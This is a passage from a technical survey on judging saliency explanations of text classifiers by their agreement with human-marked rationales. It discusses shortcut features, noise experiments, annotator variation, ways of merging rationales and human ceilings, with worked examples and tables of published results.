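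Agreement helps here only because the shift breaks the punctuation cue. If the punctuation had still matched 90 per cent of labels, the punctuation model would have remained the better one. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) give a realistic example in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. Links between genre and sentiment learned from book reviews might fail on reviews of kitchen appliances but hold for reviews of audiobooks.

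### Unfaithful saliency, and the intent people read into highlights

The first premise fails in the Spielberg review, where the saliency method highlights "enchanting" even though the model relies on the director's name. This matters in practice because agreement tracks correctness only when saliency is faithful, and a model trained to increase agreement can do so without changing what it relies on.

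Even a faithful ranking of tokens can mislead. Ray Choudhury and colleagues point out that one set of tokens is not necessarily more important than another just because its individual tokens score higher. Suppose three evidence tokens score 0.15 each and seven other tokens score about 0.08 each. Every evidence token outranks every other token, so AP and AUC are both 1, but 55 per cent of the saliency lies outside the human rationale.

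Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, describe a subtler failure, which occurs when people read human intent into highlights. They borrow the idea of social attribution, which *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes as how people explain others' behaviour, whatever its real causes. Someone who sees a highlighted phrase may assume that the model summarised the text before deciding, or that it decided first and then picked out its evidence, but the highlight doesn't show which. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) adds that evidence of this kind has no meaning until someone interprets it.

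Their example is a select-then-predict model, in which a selector picks words and a predictor classifies from those words alone. The review reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." In the training data, "Iran" is a stronger sign of a negative label than "disappointed", but people avoid giving it as a reason. A selector trained to imitate human rationales can therefore decide on "negative" because of "Iran" and pass only "disappointed" to the predictor. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would flip the prediction. The highlight matches what a person would mark and accurately records the predictor's input, but it omits the reason for the decision.

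Jacovi and Goldberg also checked whether highlights can carry information that readers wouldn't notice. A classifier that saw only the positions of the words highlighted by one early select-then-predict model reached 69.1 per cent accuracy on IMDB reviews, where guessing gives 50. They note that this doesn't prove the predictor uses the positions. They also reject plausibility as the remedy, because users need highlights that help them understand the decision, even when it is wrong, rather than highlights designed to convince them.

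### Rationales that omit part of the evidence

The e-SNLI rules provide a counterexample to the second premise. The sentence "A man plays guitar on stage" and the hypothesis "The man is famous" form a neutral pair, so workers could highlight words only in the hypothesis and would probably mark "famous". But the label also depends on the first sentence. If it were "A famous man plays guitar on stage", the hypothesis would follow. A model that ignores the first sentence and has merely learned that "famous" tends to appear in neutral pairs can agree perfectly with the workers' marks.

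### Evidence that changes its meaning

Research on OOD generalisation often assumes the third premise outright. *Invariant Learning via Probability of Sufficient and Necessary Causes* (2023) states the common version. For causal features $C$, label $Y$, source data $s$ and test data $t$,

$$P_s(Y \mid C=c) = P_t(Y \mid C=c).$$

The evidence word in the toy case satisfies this, since it matches the label 85 per cent of the time everywhere. Now suppose each review has a second evidence word, "unpredictable" or "predictable". An unpredictable plot is usually a virtue, so in film reviews this word matches the label 90 per cent of the time. In car reviews, unpredictable steering is a fault, so the word matches the label only 20 per cent of the time. A person marks both words as evidence.

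One model uses only "enchanting" or "dull" and scores 85 per cent on both film and car reviews. Another uses only "unpredictable" or "predictable" and scores 90 per cent on film reviews but 20 per cent on car reviews. Each model ranks one human-marked word first and leaves the other tied with the eight unmarked tokens, so both have an AUC of 0.75. Agreement therefore doesn't distinguish the two models, and choosing by in-distribution accuracy, measured on film reviews, would select the one that fails on car reviews.

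Collecting new marks on the car reviews would not help much. A person would still mark "unpredictable", now as a reason for a negative label, and the model would still rank it first, but as evidence for a positive one. Signed saliency for the true label would reveal the conflict, but computing it requires labels for the new data, and a researcher who had those labels could simply measure accuracy.

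Stability alone isn't enough either. Cheng and Li (2026) argue in *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification* that an image feature can stay the same across domains without being causally effective for the prediction. In text, the word "film" is stable across film reviews but nearly useless for classifying them.

### The same words, combined differently

The sentences "The romance was enchanting, not dull" and "The romance was dull, not enchanting" contain the same words but have opposite labels, and a person could reasonably mark "enchanting", "not" and "dull" in both. Suppose a model adds 2 points for "enchanting", subtracts 1 for "dull" and 0.5 for "not", and ignores everything else. Its total is 0.5 for both sentences, so it calls both positive and gets the second wrong. The three marked words still rank highest by absolute saliency in both sentences, so agreement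 is perfect.

Any set of marked tokens leaves out their order, their grammatical relations and the operation the model applied to them, and entailment depends on all three. For example, "A dog is asleep" entails "An animal is asleep", but swapping the sentences makes the pair neutral, even though "dog" and "animal" are still the words that matter.

*AutoCAD* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) shows a trained BERT model making this kind of mistake. The premise describes a cook "smiling away from the camera", and the hypothesis is "A woman not paying attention to the camera". The model labelled the pair a contradiction, which the paper attributes to over-reliance on words like "not". Yet "not" is part of what makes the hypothesis follow, so a person could well mark it too.

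Gardner, Merrill and colleagues go further in *Competency Problems* (2021), arguing that in complex language tasks every simple correlation between a single feature and the label is spurious. On that view, a model that treats "enchanting" as positive regardless of context is using a shortcut, even though every annotator's rationale includes the word.

Detecting such a model takes a test that changes the right answer. Ray Choudhury and colleagues used questions such as which of two films came out earlier, where the text gives the dates 2003 and 1932. A model can give high saliency to the titles, the dates and "earlier" and still answer from a learned word pattern, so they replaced "earlier" with "later", which reverses the answer. They counted a model as performing the expected step only if it answered both versions correctly and the expected words had significantly higher average saliency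 than the words it should ignore. Among five BERT-family models, the larger ones were more likely to rely on the right information for comparison questions, but not for questions about what a pronoun refers to. Even these models generalised poorly, which suggests they had learned specific word patterns. In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) similarly requires evidence for a language model's explanation of human decisions to rule out weaker alternatives that would look just as good.

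### A causal account of human-marked words

Whether human rationales contain stable, label-determining features is partly an empirical question, and Kaushik and colleagues proposed a way to test it. They started from counterfactually augmented data, which human editors create by rewriting a text so that the opposite label applies, changing only what they must. A linear classifier trained on ordinary film reviews had learned to treat "horror" as one of the most negative words and "romance" as one of the most positive, though both only name a genre. A rewritten horror review keeps the word "horror" but has the opposite label, so the association disappears when a model trains on both versions.

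Their explanation uses a small linear model. Let $x_1$ be the causal feature, such as the praise in a review, and $x_2$ a non-causal one, such as its genre. Both depend on a hidden common cause $z$, but only $x_1$ affects the label $y$:

$$x_1 = bz + u_1,\qquad x_2 = cz + u_2,\qquad y = ax_1 + u_y,$$

where the $u$ terms are independent noise. Linear regression on clean measurements gives $x_1$ a weight of $a$ and $x_2$ a weight of zero. If the measurement of $x_1$ is noisy, genre becomes useful as indirect evidence about the praise. With $a=b=c=1$, all variances equal to 1 and measurement noise of variance $v$ on $x_1$, their formulas reduce to

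$$\beta_1 = \frac{3}{3+2v},\qquad \beta_2 = \frac{v}{3+2v}.$$

At $v=1$ the weights are 0.60 and 0.20. At $v=4$ they are 0.27 and 0.36, so the model relies more on genre than on praise. Adding noise to $x_2$ has the opposite effect. With noise of variance 1 on both features, the weights are 0.625 and 0.125. Kaushik and colleagues argue that a deep network learning imperfect representations from limited data is much like a regression with noisy measurements. They also consider the reverse causal direction, in which the reviewer's sentiment causes the words. In that case the model uses both features even without measurement noise, but adding noise moves the weights in the same directions.

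If human-marked words play the role of $x_1$ in real text, replacing them with random words in the training data should lower OOD accuracy most. Replacing the unmarked words should lower ID accuracy but leave OOD accuracy comparatively better.

### Adding noise to rationales

Kaushik and colleagues replaced between 10 and 100 per cent of either the rationale tokens or the other tokens with random vocabulary words, then trained classifiers on the altered text. They repeated this process five times. For film reviews, the rationales were the spans that editors had changed. For natural language inference (NLI), the team used e-SNLI pairs that were labelled entailment or contradiction and had at least ten marked tokens. The table gives accuracy with no tokens replaced and with all tokens of one kind replaced. The SVM is a simple classifier based on word frequencies, and MultiNLI covers a wider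 range of genres than the training data.

| Model and training data | Test data | No noise | Rationales replaced | Other words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, film reviews | Film reviews (ID) | 87.8 | 76.7 | 78.0 |
| SVM, film reviews | Yelp (OOD) | 79.9 | 51.5 | 81.4 |
| BERT, film reviews | Film reviews (ID) | 87.4 | 69.0 | 71.3 |
| BERT, film reviews | Yelp (OOD) | 83.7 | 52.3 | 70.1 |
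| BERT, NLI | Same source (ID) | 91.6 | 71.9 | 85.4 |
| BERT, NLI | MultiNLI (OOD) | 75.6 | 53.3 | 70.8 |

The SVM results fit the prediction well. Replacing the rationales lowered accuracy by about 11 points on film reviews and left it close to chance on Yelp, whereas replacing everything else slightly improved Yelp accuracy. The BERT results fit less well, since Yelp accuracy rose to 85.4 with 10 per cent of the other words replaced but fell below the noise-free figure once the share reached 40 per cent. A similar experiment used Longformer, a transformer for long texts, with the highlights from Zaidan and colleagues' Movie Reviews. Its Yelp accuracy fell from 88.6 to 62.2 with the rationales replaced and to 84.7 with the other words replaced. The paper's text reports the second, smaller drop as a gain.

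Film reviews contain far more unmarked words than marked ones, so replacing the same percentage of each replaces fewer marked words. This makes the larger out-of-distribution loss from replacing rationales more striking. In the NLI experiment, the ten-token minimum reverses the imbalance, and Kaushik and colleagues suggest that this is why replacing rationales did more damage there even in distribution.

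They then let attention or gradient saliency choose the "rationales", and the pattern largely disappeared. For the SVM, replacing the gradient-chosen words lowered the score on film reviews by 10.3 points, nearly as much as replacing the human rationales. On Yelp, it lowered the score by only 7.7 points, compared with 28.4 for the human rationales. Replacing attention-chosen words lowered the score by about 4 points on each dataset. So the gradient-chosen words mattered for the original task, but they helped much less on Yelp than the human rationales did.

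### The same test with machine-chosen rationales

AutoCAD, a system that automatically writes counterfactual training examples, gave a more favourable result for machine-chosen words. Wen and colleagues trained a RoBERTa model and, for the examples it classified correctly, ranked words by gradient size and took the top share as rationales. These rationales had a macro-F1 of 0.46 against the human rationales in e-SNLI.

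They then masked growing shares of the selected or the unselected tokens, instead of substituting random words, and trained BERT on each version. Like Kaushik and colleagues, they kept only NLI pairs with more than nine rationale tokens. Masking the selected words reduced accuracy more sharply than masking the unselected ones on every test set, whether in-distribution, out-of-distribution or built to expose shortcuts. The results could differ from those of Kaushik and colleagues because of the stronger model, the restriction to correct predictions or the task, since the earlier study tested machine-chosen words on sentiment.

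A sharper fall in accuracy is also a weaker test than the one Kaushik and colleagues proposed. In the toy case, masking the punctuation would lower ID accuracy from 95 to 85 per cent but raise OOD accuracy from 10 to 85 per cent. OOD accuracy fell in AutoCAD's experiment, so the selected words were probably not shortcuts of that kind, but a shortcut that survived the shift would produce the same fall.

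The noise experiments give good evidence that human rationales contain information that transfers, at least from film reviews to Yelp and between sources of NLI data. They are weaker evidence about agreement scores, because every result comes from a new classifier trained on altered text. A classifier trained on the intact text may still rely on the punctuation. Replacing words also destroys their arrangement, so the experiments don't show whether a model combines the evidence correctly. And since AutoCAD's selections behaved like useful evidence with an F1 of only 0.46, a mediocre agreement score doesn't establish that a model relies on the wrong words.

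## How reliable human rationales are as a standard

The noise experiments treated the human marks as fixed, but the marks depend on the annotator, the instructions and how researchers merge several people's answers. A model's agreement score changes with all of these. Even a careful annotator can leave out evidence needed to support the label.

### Human rationales under the deletion tests

Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, applied the tests of sufficiency and comprehensiveness to the human marks themselves. Three of their six datasets are for classifying a single text: SST, Movie Reviews and WikiAttack, a collection of Wikipedia comments in which annotators marked personal attacks. The other three, e-SNLI, FEVER and MultiRC, are for relating one text to another. The researchers trained a logistic regression, a random forest, an LSTM (an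 older type of neural network) and RoBERTa on each dataset. They reversed the sufficiency scale so 1 is the best score on both tests.

In five of the six datasets, the words people marked as evidence were less sufficient for RoBERTa, the most accurate model, than for logistic regression or the random forest. Comprehensiveness showed the opposite pattern. Removing the marked words lowered RoBERTa's confidence by 0.3 to 0.5 on average, and the simpler models' confidence by far less. The same human rationale can therefore score well or poorly depending on the model.

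A low sufficiency score can result from a flaw in the human rationale or in the model. In one FEVER example, the claim is that *No Way Out* was released in 1997. The source passage names the album in its first sentence and gives the release date in its second, but the human rationale omits the title. Its sufficiency is 0.005, which is appropriate because the date can't support the claim without the title. In an e-SNLI example, a man "sits" on a couch in the premise and is "laying down" on it in the hypothesis. The annotator marked "sits" and "laying", which are all a person needs to see the contradiction, yet sufficiency is 0.002. Carton and colleagues attribute this low score to the model, which had not learned the expected rule.

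Results also differed between classes. WikiAttack annotators had nothing to mark in a harmless comment, so rationales cover under 5 per cent of the words in harmless comments and about 35 per cent in attacks. For a friendly comment ending "have a good one", the empty rationale had a sufficiency of 0.971 and a comprehensiveness of 0, because the model predicts "no attack" even for a blank input. Carton and colleagues corrected for this with a blank-input rescaling similar to the one Chrysostomou and Aletras later used. After the correction, the "no attack" rationales were barely more informative than no text at all. The correction also removed a gap in comprehensiveness between the two FEVER classes, but not the gaps in Movie Reviews and MultiRC, where deleting the marked words still affected negative predictions more than positive ones.

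A model can lose confidence without losing accuracy. On MultiRC, the human rationales had a sufficiency of 0.85, but RoBERTa was more accurate with only the marked sentences than with the whole text. On e-SNLI, where sufficiency was 0.77, accuracy fell sharply.

Carton and colleagues deleted random shares of each rationale to test whether rationales contain more than a model needs. In the three single-text datasets, sufficiency fell slowly and comprehensiveness fell quickly, which suggests that the marked words were redundant. In e-SNLI and MultiRC, sufficiency fell quickly and comprehensiveness slowly, suggesting that the marked words depend on one another. Redundancy is a problem for agreement scores because a model may need only some of the marked words. Suppose a model gives all its saliency to "enchanting" in the ten-token Spielberg review and none to the other marked words, "romance"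 and "was". "Enchanting" is enough to get the label right, but the model's AUC is only 0.67.

### Instructions and annotator quality

How much text people mark as important depends heavily on how researchers ask. In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, Chiang and Lee (2022) hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to mark the important words in 100 unambiguous texts from SST and 100 from CoS-E, a set of commonsense questions, with three workers annotating each text.

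Chiang and Lee first varied the workers' approval rate, the share of a worker's past tasks that clients had accepted. Although the instructions said that submissions with no marked words would be rejected, about 17 per cent of CoS-E submissions from the group with approval rates above 80 per cent were empty, compared with about 1.7 per cent at rates above 95 per cent. But every group, including workers with Amazon's "Master" qualification, had people who marked only the first word or chose words apparently at random. Chiang and Lee eventually selected workers by hand, based on ten trial tasks.

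With these better workers, Chiang and Lee compared seven versions of the instructions. The table shows four of them for SST. The last three columns show how well each of three saliency methods agreed with the workers' marks, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for identical marks. For each text, they used the highest kappa among the three workers.

| Instruction | Words marked | Stop words among the marks | Gradient | Integrated gradients | LIME |
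|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words that support the sentiment | 36% | 21% | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Parts that support the sentiment | 32% | 24% | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| The same, with long spans as examples | 45% | 28% | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Words whose removal would lower your confidence | 21% | 10% | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

The model and the saliency methods are the same in every row, but integrated gradients scores higher than the plain gradient under two of the instructions and lower under the other two. A benchmark built with the removal instruction would rank integrated gradients above the plain gradient, and one built with long example spans would reverse that order.

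The instructions also change the score expected by chance, because they affect how many words annotators mark. In a 20-word sentence, a random ranking has an expected AP of 0.31 under the removal instruction, where annotators mark about four words, and 0.53 when the examples are long spans, where they mark about nine.

On SST, the removal instruction also produced the most consistent marks, and showing workers example annotations did not make them agree more. Most of the SST patterns did not recur on CoS-E, where kappas were generally higher. Chiang and Lee suggest that shorter texts and shared common sense make agreement easier there.

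Researchers can also raise consistency by training annotators. *X-MuTeST* (2026), a multilingual hate-speech benchmark, had agreement of 61 to 80 per cent in its first rounds and increased it with guidance sessions and repeated annotation. More consistent marks are not necessarily better evidence, though, because guidance can also teach annotators a shared habit. *Learning to Explain* (2026) reports a very high agreement of 0.84 on SST, but its two annotators were checking rationales that a language model had already written. Annotators tend to agree more when they start from the same suggestion than when they mark a text from scratch.

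### Whether different groups mark different words

Some of the variation in rationales may be related to annotators' age and ethnicity. For *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) recruited six groups of annotators by combining two age bands (under 36 and over 37) with three ethnic groups (Black, Latino and White). After exclusions, 744 people remained, each of whom annotated about ten texts from SST, CoS-E or DynaSent (a set of sentences from customer reviews). One member of each group annotated each text, choosing a label first and then marking the evidence for it. To keep disagreement about labels out of the comparison, they compared marks only where all six people had chosen the same label, which left 152 texts from SST, 161 from CoS-E and 209 from DynaSent.

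White annotators' marks overlapped most with those of other groups, while young Black annotators' marks overlapped less, especially on the sentiment data. The researchers then computed saliency for 16 transformers, using attention rollout and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the layers to the input. On the two sentiment datasets, the models agreed better with older annotators than with younger ones of the same ethnicity, except among White annotators on SST. The groups differed little on CoS-E.

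A simpler explanation for the age pattern is that the groups marked different numbers of words. For each group, the researchers selected the model's top words in proportion to that group's average rationale length. When the model's selection and the human rationale are the same length, the token F1 expected by chance is roughly the share of words marked. On SST, young Black annotators marked 25.1 per cent of the words and young White annotators 32.7 per cent, so by chance alone the models' token F1 would be about 0.08 higher with the young White annotators. The actual gap between the best- and worst-matched groups averaged only 0.054 across the 16 models. In all six age comparisons on sentiment data, the models agreed better with the age group that had marked more words, including among White annotators on SST, where the younger group marked more. The models' average token F1 of 0.29 is close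 to chance.

The number of words annotators marked doesn't fully explain how much their rationales overlapped. On DynaSent, young Black annotators marked a slightly larger share of words than average, but their marks overlapped less with other people's. No two members of the same group marked the same text, so the study can't show whether people agree more within their group than across groups. Its results are a good reason to report who the annotators were, but weaker evidence that models reason like older people.

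Even the wording that worked best for Chiang and Lee did not lead people to mark a consistent share of the words. When Jakobsen and colleagues used the same removal instruction for CoS-E, their annotators marked 33 per cent of the words, compared with 20 per cent in the original experiment.

### Merging several people's marks

Hate speech is a harder case, because people disagree about the labels as well as the evidence. In *HateXplain*, two or three people marked the evidence in each hateful or offensive post, and they were not always the people who had labelled it. Some annotators may therefore have justified a label they would not have chosen. Some of the labels are also doubtful. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that two researchers reviewed 597 test posts on which a model's output differed from the label, and judged 335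 of them problematic.

Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, measured how far annotators agree on the evidence. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For rationales, alpha is 0.49 on HateXplain and 0.62 on HateBRXplain, a set of 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians marked by two experts. So HateXplain's annotators disagreed about half as much as people marking at random would. For labels, alpha is 0.42 and 0.75. (*HateXplain* itself gives 0.46 in its account of the labels, a figure that *Learning to Explain* lists as agreement on rationales.)

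Some of this disagreement is between answers that are equally correct. The annotators of *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset on toxic comments, gave identical answers on between 34 and 82 per cent of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected mistakes and accepted some differing answers as equally correct, agreement was at least 72 per cent on every question. Those answers concerned categories of toxicity, but two people can also pick different words that both justify a label.

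Researchers have to combine annotators' marks into one reference. They can take a majority vote, take the union of everyone's marks, or use a graded rationale, which gives each word the share of annotators who marked it. Muscato and colleagues illustrate the difference with a HateXplain post that attacks supporters of immigration. Its three annotators marked six, eight and five words. The majority rationale has six words, and the union adds "culture", "refugees" and "idiot". A model trained on majority marks selected exactly the six majority words, and one trained on graded marks selected exactly the nine in the union. Against the majority rationale, the first model has a token F1 of 1.00 and the second 0.80. Against the union, the first has 0.80 and the second 1.00.

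### A reversal between two metrics

The full experiments contain a larger reversal. One training method, masked rationale prediction (MRP), teaches a BERT model to predict hidden human marks before it learns to classify posts. Muscato and colleagues ran MRP on HateXplain with majority marks and with union marks.

| Marks used in MRP training | IOU F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.141 | 0.504 | 0.745 |
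| Union | 0.495 | 0.534 | 0.239 |

The union-trained model scores far higher on IOU F1 and far lower on AUPRC, but the two metrics use different references. IOU F1 compares the words the model selects with a set of human-marked words, whereas AUPRC compares all the model's attention weights with the graded rationale. Muscato and colleagues don't explain how they adapt AUPRC to graded marks or specify whether the human set in the union row is the majority or the union.

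The gap in IOU F1 is partly a threshold effect, as token F1 differs by only 0.03 in the table. The appendix's formula for IOU F1 is algebraically identical to token F1, but the two columns differ, so the scores must come from the main text's version, which uses a threshold such as 0.5. If a threshold of 0.5 applies to each post, a match requires a token F1 of at least 2/3. Ten posts with a token F1 of 0.5 each would then give an IOU F1 of 0, while five posts at 0.25 and five at 0.75 would have the same average token F1 but an IOU F1 of 0.5.

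The AUPRC gap is harder to dismiss. HateXplain posts average about 23 tokens, with five or six marked, and a random ranking of 23 tokens with five marked has an expected AP of 0.31. By that measure, the union-trained model's attention ranks words no better than chance. This is hard to reconcile with its token F1 of 0.534, which suggests that the columns differ in more than the metric. A fair comparison would train each model several times, since Muscato and colleagues used a single random seed, and score both models against the majority, union and graded rationales in turn. Across roughly ten training set-ups on HateXplain, the correlation between IOU F1 and AUPRC was 0.01, so choosing a model by its score on one would not help predict its score on the other.

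### Estimating a human ceiling

If people don't fully agree, a perfect score is not a sensible target for a model. Researchers can estimate a more realistic target, the human ceiling, by scoring each annotator's marks against the other annotators' marks, just as they would score a model's. The table shows these scores, measured in token F1, for the HateXplain post about immigration.

| Marks being scored | Against annotator 1 | Against annotator 2 | Against annotator 3 | Mean |
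|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | – | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Annotator 2 | 0.71 | – | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Annotator 3 | 0.91 | 0.62 | – | 0.76 |
| Model trained on majority marks | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Model trained on graded marks | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.82 |

The human ceiling for this post is 0.75, the mean of the first three rows. Both models exceed it, though they select quite different words from each other. The majority-trained model selected exactly the same words as annotator 1, but its mean is higher because it includes the model's match with annotator 1. A fair comparison leaves out each annotator in turn and scores that person and the model against the same two remaining annotators. With annotator 1 left out, the person and the model both score 0.81. Averaged over all three rounds, the model still scores 0.87, compared with 0.75 for the people.

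Scoring people against each other but the model against the majority is an easy mistake to make. Muscato and colleagues report a mean intersection-over-union between annotators of 0.35 on HateXplain and 0.67 on HateBRXplain, which corresponds to a token F1 of at most 0.52 and 0.80. Their best model reaches a token F1 of 0.681 on HateXplain, above the human figure, and 0.745 on HateBRXplain, below it. But the comparison favors the model, because a merged rationale smooths out individual slips and is easier to match than one person's marks. In the example, the annotators average 0.87 against the majority and only 0.75 against one another, partly because each person's own marks help form the majority.

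A person's marks are all ones and zeros, so their score on a ranking metric such as AP depends on how the software breaks ties, while a model's saliency scores rarely tie. Selecting as many of the model's top-scoring words as the person marked, then using token F1, avoids this problem. The human ceiling also depends on how careful the annotators were. The workers who marked only the first word would have lowered it, making every model look closer to human.

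A model that scores above the ceiling predicts the typical annotator's marks better than another annotator does. It may have learned to find the evidence that annotators agree on, or it may have learned annotation rules and habits that people follow inconsistently. Neither means that it reads better than the annotators. They understood the post well enough to mark it and still scored 0.75 against one another, so the difference between 0.75 and 0.87 can't measure understanding.

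## How far trained models agree with people

The models that exceeded the human ceiling on the HateXplain post had trained on human marks. Most classifiers train only on labels, so their training doesn't reward them for relying on the words a person would mark. Several research groups have measured how far such classifiers agree with people.

### Three kinds of network on three datasets

For *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues trained classifiers on e-SNLI, Movie Reviews and Tweet Sentiment Extraction, a set of tweets with human rationales. They compared BERT with two older kinds of network: a CNN, which detects informative short runs of words, and an LSTM, which processes the words in order. They trained each network five times from different random starts.

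They computed saliency for the true label with LIME, a sampled version of Shapley values, and occlusion, which blanks one token at a time and measures the change in the output. They also used plain gradients, gradient times input, and guided backpropagation, which passes back only non-negative gradients at certain points in the network. The table gives the MAP of whichever saliency method agreed best with the human marks.

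| Dataset | Tokens per text | Marked tokens | Random scores | BERT | CNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 27.4 | 5.3 | 0.297 | 0.624 | 0.600 | 0.511 |
| Movie Reviews | 834.9 | 56.2 | 0.079 | 0.193 | 0.125 | 0.110 |
| Tweets | 20.5 | 10.0 | 0.573 | 0.774 | 0.816 | 0.711 |

All nine results are above chance. After rescaling for chance, BERT scores 0.47 on both tweets and e-SNLI. Its raw score is much higher on tweets because annotators marked about half the words in each tweet, which raises the agreement expected by chance. On Movie Reviews, its rescaled score is only 0.12. Incomplete annotation may explain part of that gap, and so may BERT's 512-token limit, since the average review is longer.

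Besides random scores, Atanasova and colleagues used saliency from untrained networks with random weights as a baseline. With gradient times input, an untrained BERT scored 0.254 on e-SNLI, below chance, so its agreement after training reflects something it learned. For the LSTM on Movie Reviews, the trained network scored 0.110 and the untrained one 0.107. Both beat random scores, but almost none of the trained network's advantage came from training.

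### Whether more accurate models agree better

Atanasova and colleagues report that the CNN and LSTM always had lower MAP than BERT, which was also the most accurate model. They take this as a sign that performance and agreement are correlated. But in their detailed results for tweets, the CNN had higher MAP than BERT (0.816 against 0.774) and lower F1 (0.730 against 0.781). They do point out another mismatch, on e-SNLI, where the LSTM classified better than the CNN but agreed less with people.

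In seven of the nine comparisons between two networks on the same dataset, the more accurate network agrees more with people. This is weak evidence that accuracy and agreement are linked in general, because the networks differ in structure and in the amount of text used to pretrain them. The result on tweets also depends on the saliency method. BERT and the CNN have the same MAP, 0.774, with gradient times input. BERT is slightly ahead with LIME, 0.745 to 0.737, and the CNN is clearly ahead with Shapley sampling, 0.789 to 0.716.

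High agreement also did not guarantee faithful saliency. To test faithfulness, the researchers masked the most salient 10 per cent of tokens, then 20 per cent and so on, and measured the area under the resulting performance curve. A lower area is better because it means performance fell sooner. For BERT on e-SNLI, gradient times input had both the highest agreement and the best faithfulness, with an area of 37.1 against 56.1 for random scores. On Movie Reviews it again had the highest agreement, more than twice the chance level, but its area was 50.2 against 49.3 for random scores, so it was apparently no better than chance at finding the words BERT's predictions depended on.

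### How much the score depends on the saliency method

The same saliency method can give very different agreement scores depending on how its outputs are combined. BERT represents each token with 768 numbers, so gradient times input produces 768 products per token. Averaging them gives a MAP of 0.356 on e-SNLI, close to the chance level of 0.297. Taking their L2 norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) gives 0.624. Adding up the products, the usual form of the method, ranks tokens exactly as averaging does. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that averaging smooths out the differences between tokens. Positive and negative products can also cancel in an average, which the L2 norm prevents by squaring them.

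Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, measured how far saliency methods agree with one another. They used Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of tokens in two rankings. With $C$ pairs in the same order and $D$ in opposite orders, and no ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}.$$

The researchers trained DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and an LSTM that reads in both directions on five datasets. They compared attention with five other methods, including DeepLIFT, which measures how the network's internal values differ from those for a reference input. Grad-SHAP uses integrated gradients to approximate Shapley values, and Deep-SHAP uses DeepLIFT. The table shows the mean tau on SST.

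| Methods compared | DistilBERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| LIME and attention | 0.14 | 0.13 |

A tau of 0.05 means two methods put a pair of tokens in the same order only about 52 per cent of the time. For DistilBERT, even the two methods that approximate Shapley values gave nearly unrelated rankings. For the LSTM, the close agreement between methods mostly disappeared on tasks with two sentences. On SNLI, the inference dataset underlying e-SNLI, the tau between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT was 0.25.

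A low tau can overstate the disagreement that matters when comparing methods with human rationales. Suppose two methods rank the words of the Spielberg review. Both put "enchanting", "romance" and "was" first, in that order, but they rank the other seven words in opposite orders. Of the 45 pairs, 21 are reversed, so tau is 0.07, although both methods have an AP and AUC of 1. Neely and colleagues give a real example from a review that calls a film "about as interesting as an insurance commercial". The mean tau between methods was 0.01, yet the methods' highlights looked broadly similar.

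They advise against judging attention by its rank correlation with other saliency methods, since those methods don't agree among themselves and there may be no single ideal ranking. They recommend instead trying several methods and having people check which explanations fit human intuition for the task. That may help in choosing a display for users, but a researcher who picks the saliency method that best matches people can't then use the match as evidence of how the model reasons, because the match was the reason for choosing the method.

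### The same sentences in three languages

A translated corpus lets researchers compare agreement across languages on the same content. Jørgensen, Caccavale and colleagues (2022), in *Are Multilingual Sentiment Models Equally Right for the Right Reasons?*, machine-translated 250 English sentences from SST into Danish and Italian and corrected the translations by hand. Native speakers marked the passages that supported the sentiment and ranked up to five words by importance. To check the marks, the researchers asked nine people to guess the sentiment of 28 examples. The participants were right 82 per cent of the time with the evidence highlighted and 70 per cent without it.

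The researchers trained two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, on English, Danish, Italian or all three, and tested each version on every language. They computed saliency with LIME and SHAP and used AUC for the marked passages. For the ranked words they used rank-biased overlap (RBO), which can compare a person's short list with a model's full ranking. If $A_d$ is the share of words that the top $d$ places of two lists have in common, the basic formula is

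$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{d-1}A_d .$$

A smaller $p$ gives more weight to the top of the lists. Because annotators ranked three words on average, the researchers chose 0.68, which puts about 86 per cent of the weight on the first three places. They used a version of RBO that extrapolates from lists of unequal length.

| Metric | Saliency method | English | Italian | Danish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
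| AUC | SHAP | 0.689 | 0.692 | 0.674 |
| AUC | LIME | 0.662 | 0.672 | 0.647 |
| RBO | SHAP | 0.509 | 0.490 | 0.485 |
| RBO | LIME | 0.520 | 0.517 | 0.496 |

Danish has the lowest average in every row, but by no more than 0.025. These averages include models that had no sentiment training in Danish. XLM-R trained on Danish had an RBO of 0.559 with SHAP on the Danish sentences, the highest SHAP figure in the study, so the low Danish averages partly reflect poor transfer from other languages.

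XLM-R was always most accurate on English, even after training on Italian or Danish, but it did not agree better with people on English. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that its advantage in English makes it more prone to spurious correlations, but the evidence for this is thin. The Italian-trained version was 84.2 per cent accurate on English and 82.6 per cent on Italian. With SHAP, its AUC was lower on English than on Italian (0.706 against 0.718), but its RBO was higher (0.555 against 0.528).

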